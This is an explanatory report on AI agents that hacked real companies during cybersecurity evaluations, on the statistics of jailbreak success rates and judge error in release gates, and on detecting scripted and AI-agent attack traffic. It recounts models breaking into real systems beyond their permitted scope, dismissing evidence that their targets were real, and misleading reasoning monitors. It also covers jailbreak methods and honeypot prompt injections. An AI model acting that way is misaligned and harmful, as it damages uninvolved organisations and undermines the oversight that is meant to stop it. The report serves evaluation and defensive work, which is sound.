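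METR and Redwood's investigation was limited in time and scope. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The inquiry therefore provides good evidence about the agents' behaviour that week, but much weaker evidence about why OpenAI missed the signs in May and June.

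### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three models had each broken into a real organisation's systems. Irregular had built the evaluations, which should have had no internet connection, but a setup error had left one open.

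Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model compromised a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

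Anthropic started its review on 23 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach by then had not noticed anything. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest of these incidents had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught them. The criticism seems fair, since the review began two days after OpenAI's announcement.

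The first search also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for an outside investigation by METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

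Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models, which had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It later concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. Researchers could reach this conclusion because stored transcripts let them restart a model partway through a run and change what it saw. When they restarted the research model that had stopped on its own, it continued attacking in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

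Meta's incident came from the same kind of test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the hacked company's internal systems.

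Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, again during a test by Irregular. Google says it detected this in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. It confirmed the incidents publicly only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, so it isn't clear who noticed first. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases after identifying the companies as real, and does not consider the behaviour misaligned. Anthropic's reruns are a reason for caution about that conclusion, because a model that stops in one run may not stop in another.

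METR has also searched its own evaluations, and said in an August security update (METR, 2026) that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### What testers changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

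- Run tests without internet access by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape the sandbox first, under close supervision and with no internet connection.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.
- Tell the model which systems it may attack, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a valid instruction even if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
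- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes outside its permitted scope.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Irregular, an AI security company, plans to recheck each evaluation before it runs, partly because a fictional company's name may have become a real web address since the evaluation was written.

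Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that some evaluations lose their purpose under full isolation. The UK AI Security Institute, which makes Inspect, deliberately allowed internet access in a July test. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. This 8% rate is far above Irregular's 1 in 10,000, but it covers only runs of one challenge with open internet access, while Irregular's covers all its advanced simulations.

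Anyone who allows internet access depends heavily on monitoring, which is difficult when the permitted activity is hacking. Irregular found that most existing classifiers also flag legitimate attacks. A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors that read it. Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when tested on the old transcripts because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. The UK institute discovered its incident from unusual data transfers leaving its systems, a signal that did not depend on the model's account of what it was doing.

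## Attack success rates and the decision to release

A release gate usually compares an attack success rate with a limit, but that rate depends on what the tester counts. Suppose the pool's developers make ten attempts at each of 100 goals and get these invented results:

| Rate | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Per attempt** | 30 of 1,000 attempts succeed | 3% |
| **Per goal, one try** | 4 of 100 goals fall to the first attempt | 4% |
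| **Per goal, after ten tries** | 12 of 100 goals fall at least once | 12% |

All three rates describe the same chatbot on the same night. If the gate's limit is 5%, the release passes on two of them and fails on the third.

### From one try to many

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

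If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A similar gap appears in real data from Crucible, where 1.97% of queries succeeded but players solved 48.79% of the challenges they attempted.

Real attempts are not independent, however. For the pool's chatbot, with a 3% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts that attacks will achieve 26% of goals within ten tries, but they achieved only 12%. The formula's estimate is too high because some goals are much harder than others. If half of a suite's goals have a 4% chance of success per try and the rest are impossible, the average is still 2%, but attacks will achieve only about 49% of goals within 100 tries. Attempts on the same goal can also affect each other. A search strategy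 uses failed attempts to choose the next one, which makes later tries more likely to work, while resending one prompt to a model with its randomness switched off mostly produces the same reply.

Estimating p separately for each goal can still underestimate the success rate over many tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. It estimated each goal's p from 100 tries, then used the formula to predict the success rate after 1,000 and compared that with the actual rate. The predictions were never too high and were 12 percentage points too low on average. When all 100 tries at a goal fail, its p is estimated as zero, so the formula predicts that no number of further tries will succeed, but for some of these goals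 one eventually does.

They solve this by fitting a curve to the spread of difficulty across all the goals, which reduced the average error to 1.7 points. Under this model, the share of goals still unbroken after N tries is roughly proportional to N^−α, where α is small if many goals are very hard. With α = 0.4, making ten times as many tries leaves about 40% as many goals unbroken.

Allowing more tries can also change which attack looks best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters in the request did worse than a model trained to attack on the first try, but had overtaken it by the 15th try.

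Published comparisons sometimes give one attack more tries than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study that reported 89% success for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack was scored on the best of 392 replies per goal, and the older one on a single reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the comparison is little help in judging which attack is better. They also sent undisguised requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature and got an 83% success rate. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had scored 88% on that model, with a different judge.

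### Sampling error

Suppose a suite makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. The 95% upper bound after n attempts with no successes is about 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

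Comparing two versions takes more data than most people expect. Suppose 30 of 1,000 attempts succeed on the old chatbot and 45 of 1,000 on the new one. That looks like a 50% increase. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error, using the combined rate of 3.75%:

z = (0.045 − 0.030) / √(0.0375 × 0.9625 × 2/1,000) ≈ 1.8

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a z-score of at least 1.96, so the developers can't call this a regression. They could with a one-sided test, which checks only whether the new version is worse and requires 1.64. They have to choose the test before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to pick the one that lets them ship.

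This calculation ignores which goals fell. If the suite had 1,000 different goals and tried each once on both versions, the developers could pair the results:

| | New version holds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version holds** | 950 | 20 |
| **Old version fails** | 5 | 25 |

The totals are still 30 and 45, but the 975 goals with the same result on both versions drop out of the comparison. Among the other 25, the new version did worse on 20 and better on 5, which gives z = (20 − 5)/√25 = 3, good evidence of a regression. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing wherever two models answer the same questions, because it removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing and averaging over repeated answers can together detect differences several times smaller.

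Repeated attempts at the same goal have the opposite effect. The pool's actual suite made ten attempts at each of 100 goals, for 1,000 in total. Suppose all 15 extra successes came from two goals that no earlier attempt had achieved, with eight of ten attempts now succeeding on one and seven of ten on the other. If the developers treat each goal as one observation, z falls to about 1.4. They have good reason to rerun those two goals, but little evidence that the chatbot has become more vulnerable overall.

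Statisticians call this clustering. Miller found that accounting for it tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Clustering also matters when no attack succeeds. If 300 attempts are ten near-identical tries at each of 30 goals, the upper bound on the success rate could be close to 10% instead of 1%. The free statistics library described in *evalci* (2026) handles clustering by resampling whole groups of related results instead of single answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

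If a suite reports 20 categories separately, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The *evalci* library can correct for this by raising the threshold of evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### Judge error

So far the judge has made no mistakes. A real judge has a sensitivity, which is another name for its true positive rate, and a specificity, which is one minus its false positive rate. If p is now the true success rate, then

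observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose the true attack success rate p is 1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. In 10,000 attempts, the judge catches 90 of the 100 real successes and wrongly flags 297 of the 9,900 failures. The observed rate is 3.9%, and more than three-quarters of the reported successes are mistakes. With this judge, a chatbot that resisted every attack would still score 3% and would fail a release gate with a 2% limit.

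Repeated tries make this worse. If a tool tries each goal 100 times and counts any flag from the judge as a success, it will report success on about 95% of goals, even against a chatbot that never fails. This assumes the judge's mistakes are independent.

Simple keyword rules can have far lower specificity. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Such rules have a false positive rate of roughly 30% on modern models, according to the paper. At that rate, if 1% of attacks on a target succeeded, the rules would count nearly a third as successful.

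Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.0087/0.87, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen devised the formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge.

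The correction needs a sample of human-labelled replies that includes real successes and real failures. When successes are rare, the corrected rate depends mostly on the judge's specificity. If that specificity is actually 98%, the same observed rate implies a true rate of 2.1%, and at 96% the corrected rate is negative. To measure a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point, people would need to label about 1,100 failed attacks.

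The pool's developers could instead have someone read all 387 flagged replies to remove the false alarms, and read a sample of the other 9,613 to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

A gate's limit can also account for the judge's errors. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the observed rate, then lower it to allow for uncertainty in both the test and the labels. Suppose a chatbot with a true rate of 2% or more should have at most a 5% chance of passing the pool's gate. With the same judge, 10,000 independent attempts and human labels for 1,000 failed attacks and 100 successful ones, the observed rate must be below 3.8%. The chatbot scores 3.9% and fails, although its true rate is half the 2% limit. More attempts would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. With labels for 10,000 failed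 attacks, the limit on the observed rate would rise to about 4.3% and the chatbot would pass.

### How reliable are the judges?

Recent studies disagree about how many mistakes judges make on attack outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under five attack methods. The judges did little better than guessing, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

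The sample was unusually hard because people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, so the result doesn't mean that judges get nearly half of all replies wrong. But testers count flagged replies as successful attacks, and by the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these replies (22%) harmful. (The paper's printed percentages are swapped.) Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong answer.

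These mistakes inflated the success rates of some attacks more than others. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful, so the judge can have thousands of chances to make an error. In a comparison of attacks on one small model, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false positives.

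*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested six evaluators on two human-labelled datasets and found that several, including StrongREJECT, agreed strongly with the human labels. Different samples probably explain much of the conflict between the two studies.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, checked its judge against 600 human labels. The judge matched the human labels 89% of the time, with a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate of 23.6%. If those error rates held everywhere, the measured attack success rate would be too high when the true rate was below about 9% and too low when it was above that.

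A judge's error rates probably vary with the outputs it grades. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of a model's output could raise a judge's false negative rate by as much as 24 percentage points. Chouldechova and colleagues show how such variation can distort a comparison. In their example, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one system it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, giving an observed success rate of 46%. On the other it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, giving 60%. A team that corrected both results with labels from only one system would still find a false difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify any sharing of labels between models.

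These problems make published success rates hard to compare. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers often took their definition of success from an earlier dataset or judge without stating it. It also ran eight evaluators on the same outputs. The choice of evaluator changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked more robust. That experiment was small, with two open models and human labels from one person.

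The attack goals can also be flawed if they include requests that a model can answer without failing. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in one set of supposedly harmful requests. They judged only one of the set's ten requests about political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

### Scoring the request as well as the reply

A model can easily get a low attack success rate by refusing everything. This problem is particularly serious in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data and testing company Scale deals with it. Scale sells red-teaming tests to AI developers, so it benefits when the tests seem necessary.

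Scale's graders give every conversation two scores. They score the request before reading the reply, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Together, the scores determine the severity of the failure. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

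In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged whether each reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on:

| Models | Prompts that produced a violation |
|---|---|
| Worst model, with openly downloadable weights | 44% |
| Every closed frontier model | Under 16% |
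| Best two models | Under 1% |

The differences are far too large for sampling error to explain. The two results under 1% also show that the judge rarely flagged safe replies from those models, since frequent false positives would have raised the rates. These results don't show how many violations the judge missed.

These percentages count only violations, so a model that refused all 1,849 prompts would have scored 0%. A developer who makes release conditional on such a rate also needs a limit on refusals of legitimate requests. Each prompt was also a single message, whereas Scale itself advises testing a model as a coding agent that can write and run programs.

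### "The suite passed, so the release is safe"

This argument needs four premises:

1. The suite covers the ways in which the release could cause serious harm.
2. The testers tried as hard as real attackers will.
3. The judge recognised the attacks that succeeded.
4. The system that passed is the one that ships.

Coverage is hardest to establish for rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean run, one with no failures, should change a tester's mind. If a model fails on either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the worse rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Even a clean run of 100,000 prompts cannot halve those odds when the worse rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the alternative is half that rate.

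Benchmarks can still be useful in Kaur's analysis. A few hundred prompts are enough to test for harms that occur on about 1% of prompts, and a run of 520 prompts with no failures is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. But the calculation assumes that test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive. Attackers choose their prompts, so a kind of attack missing from the test suite may be common a week after release.

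Attacker effort can greatly change the result. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested models with random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, then with combinations that experts chose. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model | 1,000 random combinations | 500 expert combinations |
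|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 63 universal jailbreaks | 385 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 18 | 231 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0 | 0 |

A release test that relied on random search would have made Gemini look fairly strong, with an attack success rate of 1.8%, but experts succeeded with 46% of their combinations. The two 0% rates are good evidence about these techniques, but the test left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues say that passing does not guarantee security.

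The judge may miss a whole type of success. If it missed a random quarter of successes, the upper bound on the attack success rate after 300 clean attempts would rise only from 1% to about 1.3%. But if it missed every harmful reply in Welsh, the developers would not detect the chatbot's weakness in Welsh however many attempts they made. Eiras and colleagues report that adversarial changes to the output led some judges to classify every harmful reply as safe.

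**An identical target** is the easiest premise to check, but it is also easy to violate. The pool's developers can compare the release with the versions in the test record. If someone loosened a filter after the test, the result applies to a different product. Matching versions may still not be enough because, as Kaur notes, a model that detects a test can behave differently during it.

### What a gate can justify

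One confirmed successful attack can justify blocking a release without any statistics. If the chatbot cancels a stranger's swimming lesson once, that shows it can, even if 1,000 other attempts failed. A sensible gate therefore blocks the release after one confirmed success on a severe goal or an old regression case.

A pass supports only a narrow claim, such as "With 95% confidence, and after correcting for judge error, fewer than 2% of attempts of these kinds succeed against this version." The claim should also state the number of tries per goal. The threshold should allow for noise, since practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that fluctuating judge scores make thresholds hard to enforce.

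Developers can make a pass more informative by also running the suite on a version they know is weak. If the suite can't break that version, its failure to break a newer one is little evidence of safety. Kaur shows that if an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the target is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it breaks 90% of both, a failed campaign leaves those odds unchanged.

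The more attacks a released model will face, the lower its proven attack success rate needs to be. About 3,000 independent attempts with no successes would show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeed. If attackers then sent 100,000 similar attempts, about 100 would still succeed at a rate just under that limit, and the operator would have to find them in production traffic.

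## What separates scripted attack traffic from human users

A program that makes 100,000 attempts on a chatbot usually sends them faster, at steadier intervals and in more similar wording than a person would. An operator can measure these differences easily, without working out what the sender wants. But harmless programs show the same patterns, so the measurements mostly help distinguish programs from people.

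### Volume, timing and network addresses

An account's volume is the number of requests it sends over a long period, and its rate is the number in a short window, such as a minute. An attacker who spreads requests out can have a high volume and an ordinary rate. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes a campaign to find misconfigured servers that would give access to commercial models. Two network addresses opened 80,469 sessions in eleven days, starting on 28 December 2025. They averaged about five sessions a minute. A person could keep up that pace for a few minutes but not for eleven days, so a weekly total would reveal more about whether the traffic was scripted than a limit on requests per minute.

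High volume often has an innocent cause. In Barking Iguana's *Detecting Misuse of a Public GenAI Assistant*, a worked scenario for software developers, one account processes about ten times as much text per session as the typical user. The account belongs to a translation agency that is using the service as intended.

Scripts often send requests at more regular intervals than people, who stop to read each reply and pause for varying lengths of time. One simple measure of regularity is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the average gap. A script with gaps of 30, 30, 31, 29 and 30 seconds scores 0.02, while a person with gaps of 12, 95, 40, 8 and 210 seconds scores about 1. However, a company's scheduled jobs also score close to zero, and an attacker can raise a script's score by adding random delays.

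A person at home usually connects from one or two network addresses. Attackers often use many to stay below the limits on each address. In May 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig recorded an intruder sending 12 calls to a cloud service from 11 addresses in 22 seconds. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes almost 3,000 attempts to steal credentials from decoy AI servers, sent from more than 20 rotating addresses. The requests had a consistent structure, which Zenity took as a sign of automated tooling.

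An innocent user's IP address can change too, for example when a phone leaves the home wifi. A whole office may share one address, so an operator who slows it down to stop one employee will slow down everyone there.

### Wording, variation and retries

Scripts tend to repeat prompts. The two addresses GreyNoise observed sent "hi" 32,716 times and asked how many states there are in the United States 27,778 times. GreyNoise thinks the senders chose harmless questions to find out which models would answer without setting off an alert. But a program that checks whether a service is working might also send "hi" all day. Many ordinary applications also place each user's words inside the same long template, so thousands of their prompts can be nearly identical.

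Systematic variation is more informative. In Crucible's cinema-snack challenge, the script that eventually succeeded hid its request for the forbidden table inside a comment, attached the comment to a harmless query about films, and kept changing both. A developer who compares 200 wordings of a customer-service prompt produces a similar series of near-copies, but the attacker uses every version to request something the target refuses to give.

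A program can respond to a refusal almost immediately, whereas a person has to read it and think of something else to try. An operator can therefore look for a refusal followed at once by a variant of the refused request. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes this behaviour on decoy servers that would not open a session until the visitor named the model it ran on. One AI agent left the name out, received an error, and sent a complete request two seconds later. Another, after several refusals, tried five different names in less than half a second.

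Legitimate software also corrects and resends rejected requests, and legitimate users rephrase questions that a filter refuses by mistake, so a single retry is weak evidence of an attack. In Barking Iguana's scenario, one user asks the same forbidden question in twenty ways until a version gets through, then stops for a day and starts again. Each message looks unremarkable and the rate is low, so only someone who reads the messages together will notice the pattern.

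### Client strings and other labels

Web requests usually carry a client string, or User-Agent, that names the program that sent them. The sender can write anything there, so an attacker can easily disguise a script as a browser, though some are careless and don't.

*How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (Clark, 2026) describes attacks that Sysdig observed, mostly on software used to run or connect language models. Many of the client strings contained "ctf", short for capture-the-flag, a kind of hacking contest. The strings also often included the name of the product under attack and the number of one of its known vulnerabilities. Similar labels appeared where attackers don't need them, in passwords beginning "MioCtf!", an access key called "test-ctf-key" and a cloud session called "cve-scan".

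Clark suggests that the attackers got past a coding assistant's safety training by telling it the attack code was for a contest, and that the assistant then used this cover story when naming things in the code. This fits the labels well, but Sysdig could not see the attackers' prompts. Clark also argues that several operators came up with the trick independently, because two addresses that Sysdig attributes to different operators sent identical client strings. A shared tool seems at least as likely, since one of those strings was as specific as "ctf-langflow-autologin-fast".

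The labels are easy to search for, but a narrow rule can miss most of them. Clark's first rule matches only one of the five client strings in his first list because it allows too little variation at the start and end. His second, broader rule matches all the client strings he reports. He considers a full vulnerability number the most durable sign, but only two of the reported strings contain one in the standard form.

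A client string that mentions a vulnerability is good reason to investigate, because ordinary client strings almost never do. But an attacker can remove the label by editing a line of code, so traffic without it isn't necessarily safe. The cover story can also fool defenders. Clark reports that language models analysing this traffic took it for harmless activity.

### The Crucible study

Mulla and colleagues had an unusually large set of attacks in which to look for these signals. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 Crucible users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. A single user made 37,698 of them. The researchers separated scripts from people in four steps:

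1. They split each user's attempts on a challenge into sessions at gaps of more than five minutes, and discarded sessions that lasted less than a second.
2. They applied simple rules. A session was automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in any 60 seconds, and manual if it had ten or fewer. The rules settled 7,603 sessions, and the researchers labelled another 159 by hand.
3. They trained a classifier on these labels and used it to pick out likely automated sessions among the rest.
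4. Two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, read the sessions that the classifier had picked out.

These steps produced the study's count of 868 automated sessions. The number of requests was the most important feature in the classifier, with an importance score of 9,875, followed by the diversity of network addresses (6,106) and the regularity of timing (4,640).

Volume ranks first partly because the rules in step 2 defined automation by volume and rate, and the classifier was trained on the labels those rules produced. The second feature, which Mulla and colleagues call an "IP diversity ratio", may have the same circularity. They don't give a formula, but if the ratio is the number of addresses divided by the number of requests, it shrinks as a session gets longer. A user with one address would score 0.1 after ten requests and 0.001 after 1,000.

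The rules also miss some scripts. A script that succeeds on its tenth request and stops is counted as a person. One that sends a request every six minutes produces a series of single-request sessions, which presumably last less than a second and so are excluded from the data.

The two judges often disagreed. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881, so they agreed on at most 66% of the sessions that either one flagged. Mulla and colleagues say they counted a session as automated if either judge did, but they report 868 sessions, and that rule should have given at least 881. They acknowledge that their method probably mistakes some people with steady habits for scripts, and their description of it gives no error rate.

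The reported averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session also exaggerate the difference. If the manual figure is right, the 18,944 manual sessions account for about 151,600 attempts. The remaining attempts average no more than about 72 per automated session, which is still nine times the manual average.

Users who automated at least some of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automated sessions made many more attempts, however, so the comparison does not hold effort constant. People who write attack scripts may also be more skilled or more determined. Manual solves were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues warn that this too is partly a selection effect, since few people write a script for something they can solve by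 hand in a minute or two.

For an operator, the totals matter more than the rates. On Crucible, only 347 of about 6,600 user-challenge pairs involved any automation, and they produced about 240 of the roughly 3,230 solved challenges. A perfect script detector would therefore have missed more than nine-tenths of the successful attacks.

Since Crucible had no ordinary users, the study cannot show how many innocent people such a detector would flag.

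### Telling AI agents from scripts and people

AI agents make it harder to tell scripts from people because they are programs that read and respond to what they find. Researchers have studied them with honeypots, decoy systems built to attract attackers. A honeypot has no customers, so its operator can try tests that would annoy the users of a real service.

Reworr and Volkov (2024) combined two tests on a decoy server that accepted remote logins, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. They planted instructions in the server's text, such as a request to enter the command "cat8193" before doing anything else. An ordinary script would ignore the instruction, but an agent or a person might follow it. They also measured reply time to distinguish agents from people. Their own GPT-4o agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

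In about three months, the server received 8,130,731 attempts, and only eight visitors looked like possible agents. One followed the planted instructions but often waited more than ten seconds between commands, so it may have been a person playing along. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, later showed 14 possible agents among 16.6 million interactions, and only three of those agents had passed both tests.

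These counts probably miss many agents, especially recent ones. The tests can find only agents that obey a planted instruction, and the time limit came from one fairly fast model. In a log published by Pasquini and colleagues, an agent running Kimi K3 sent a 61-word notice 6.3 seconds after its previous request. The 1.7-second test would have missed it, even though nobody types 61 words in six seconds. Comparing response time with message length would work better, but a person who pastes in prepared text would look like a machine.

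Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether a planted instruction could make an agent reveal its model. In 30 runs, the agents sent 27 replies to the address they were given, but none named the right model. Any reply still shows that the visitor is not a simple script. However, in a subset of 21 runs, the agent recognised the instruction as a prompt injection every time, and in 12 of those runs it concluded that the server was a trap.

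In an alternative design, the decoy server released credentials only to visitors who named their model and wrote a few short work records. In a direct comparison, this produced the right name in 14 of 15 runs. When agents were told to lie, they gave a false name 92% of the time, but their writing style still identified the model out of 15 candidates in 77% of those runs.

Another trap identified the harness that runs the agent's commands. It held a request open for 150 seconds to see when the caller would disconnect, and checked whether several requests arrived at once or one after another. In 92% of runs, these checks and a test of how the harness altered leaked passwords correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use.

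These results show that agents leave recognisable traces even when they give false names. But all the visitors were agents instructed to attack, so the percentages do not measure how well the traps separate agents from people, or hostile agents from harmless ones. Three of the four harnesses are popular general-purpose products, and a harmless agent using one to book a train ticket, for example, would presumably disconnect after the same number of seconds.

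Instructions hidden from people can also help detect software, but they don't show whether it is attacking. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a personal website that carried such instructions in white text one pixel high. Anything that followed them was almost certainly software, so there was no need to measure reply times. But that software could have been an assistant looking something up for its owner.

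Evidence from single cases is even weaker. Candela's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild* attributes 58 requests over 19 minutes to an AI agent because they came in bursts and their client strings switched between a browser and programming tools. But the requests all came from an exit of Tor, an anonymity network that puts many people's traffic behind one address, so several visitors could have produced the same pattern.

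### Regular, fast and repetitive, therefore an attack?

Four invented cases show where this inference breaks down:

| Case | Fast | Regular | Repetitive | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A customer's nightly benchmark** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **A coding agent working for a person** | In bursts | No | Sometimes | No |
| **A person pasting from a list of jailbreaks** | No | No | Matches known text | Yes |
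| **A script that sends one variant every ten minutes** | No | Yes, unless it adds random delays | Yes | Yes |

The benchmark is harmless even though it has all three properties. It may even contain real jailbreaks if the customer is testing its own application. The pool's developers run 2,000 such tests a night, and the company that hosts their model would see every one.

A coding agent can look more like a scripted attack as its task gets harder, because each time a test fails, it changes a line and tries again within seconds. If it is fixing a security flaw, some of its requests may also resemble an attack.

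A person who pastes jailbreaks from a list by hand would escape most automation detectors. Ten pasted jailbreaks over half an hour would count as a manual session under Crucible's rules. The wording of the prompts is the best clue, because other people will have used the same list.

A slow script that sends one request every ten minutes makes 144 attempts a day, or about 1,000 a week, without coming near a rate limit. If the operator groups traffic into sessions that end after five minutes of inactivity, each of the script's requests will appear in a separate session. Keeping a longer history for each account solves this problem but requires more storage and computing.

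Some real traffic is hard to classify even after investigation. According to SecurityWeek, GreyNoise believes that security researchers or bug hunters were behind another campaign it recorded, but has not ruled out a less innocent purpose. Zenity found an autonomous hacking agent instructed to run for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission, but repeated retry commands in its logs suggested that a person was steering it. A detector that labels traffic as either "script" or "person" could not classify that session correctly.

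### Which signals still work on an API

On a chat website, knowing that an account is automated can help identify attackers. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to attackers, and that 60% of the attackers use scripts but only 2% of the innocent users do. Flagging every scripted account would catch 60 attackers and 198 innocent users, so about 23% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers, compared with 1% of all accounts.

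If the service is instead an API, where all the attackers and 95% of the innocent customers use scripts, the same rule would flag 100 attackers and 9,405 innocent customers. Its precision would be about 1%, only slightly better than picking accounts at random.

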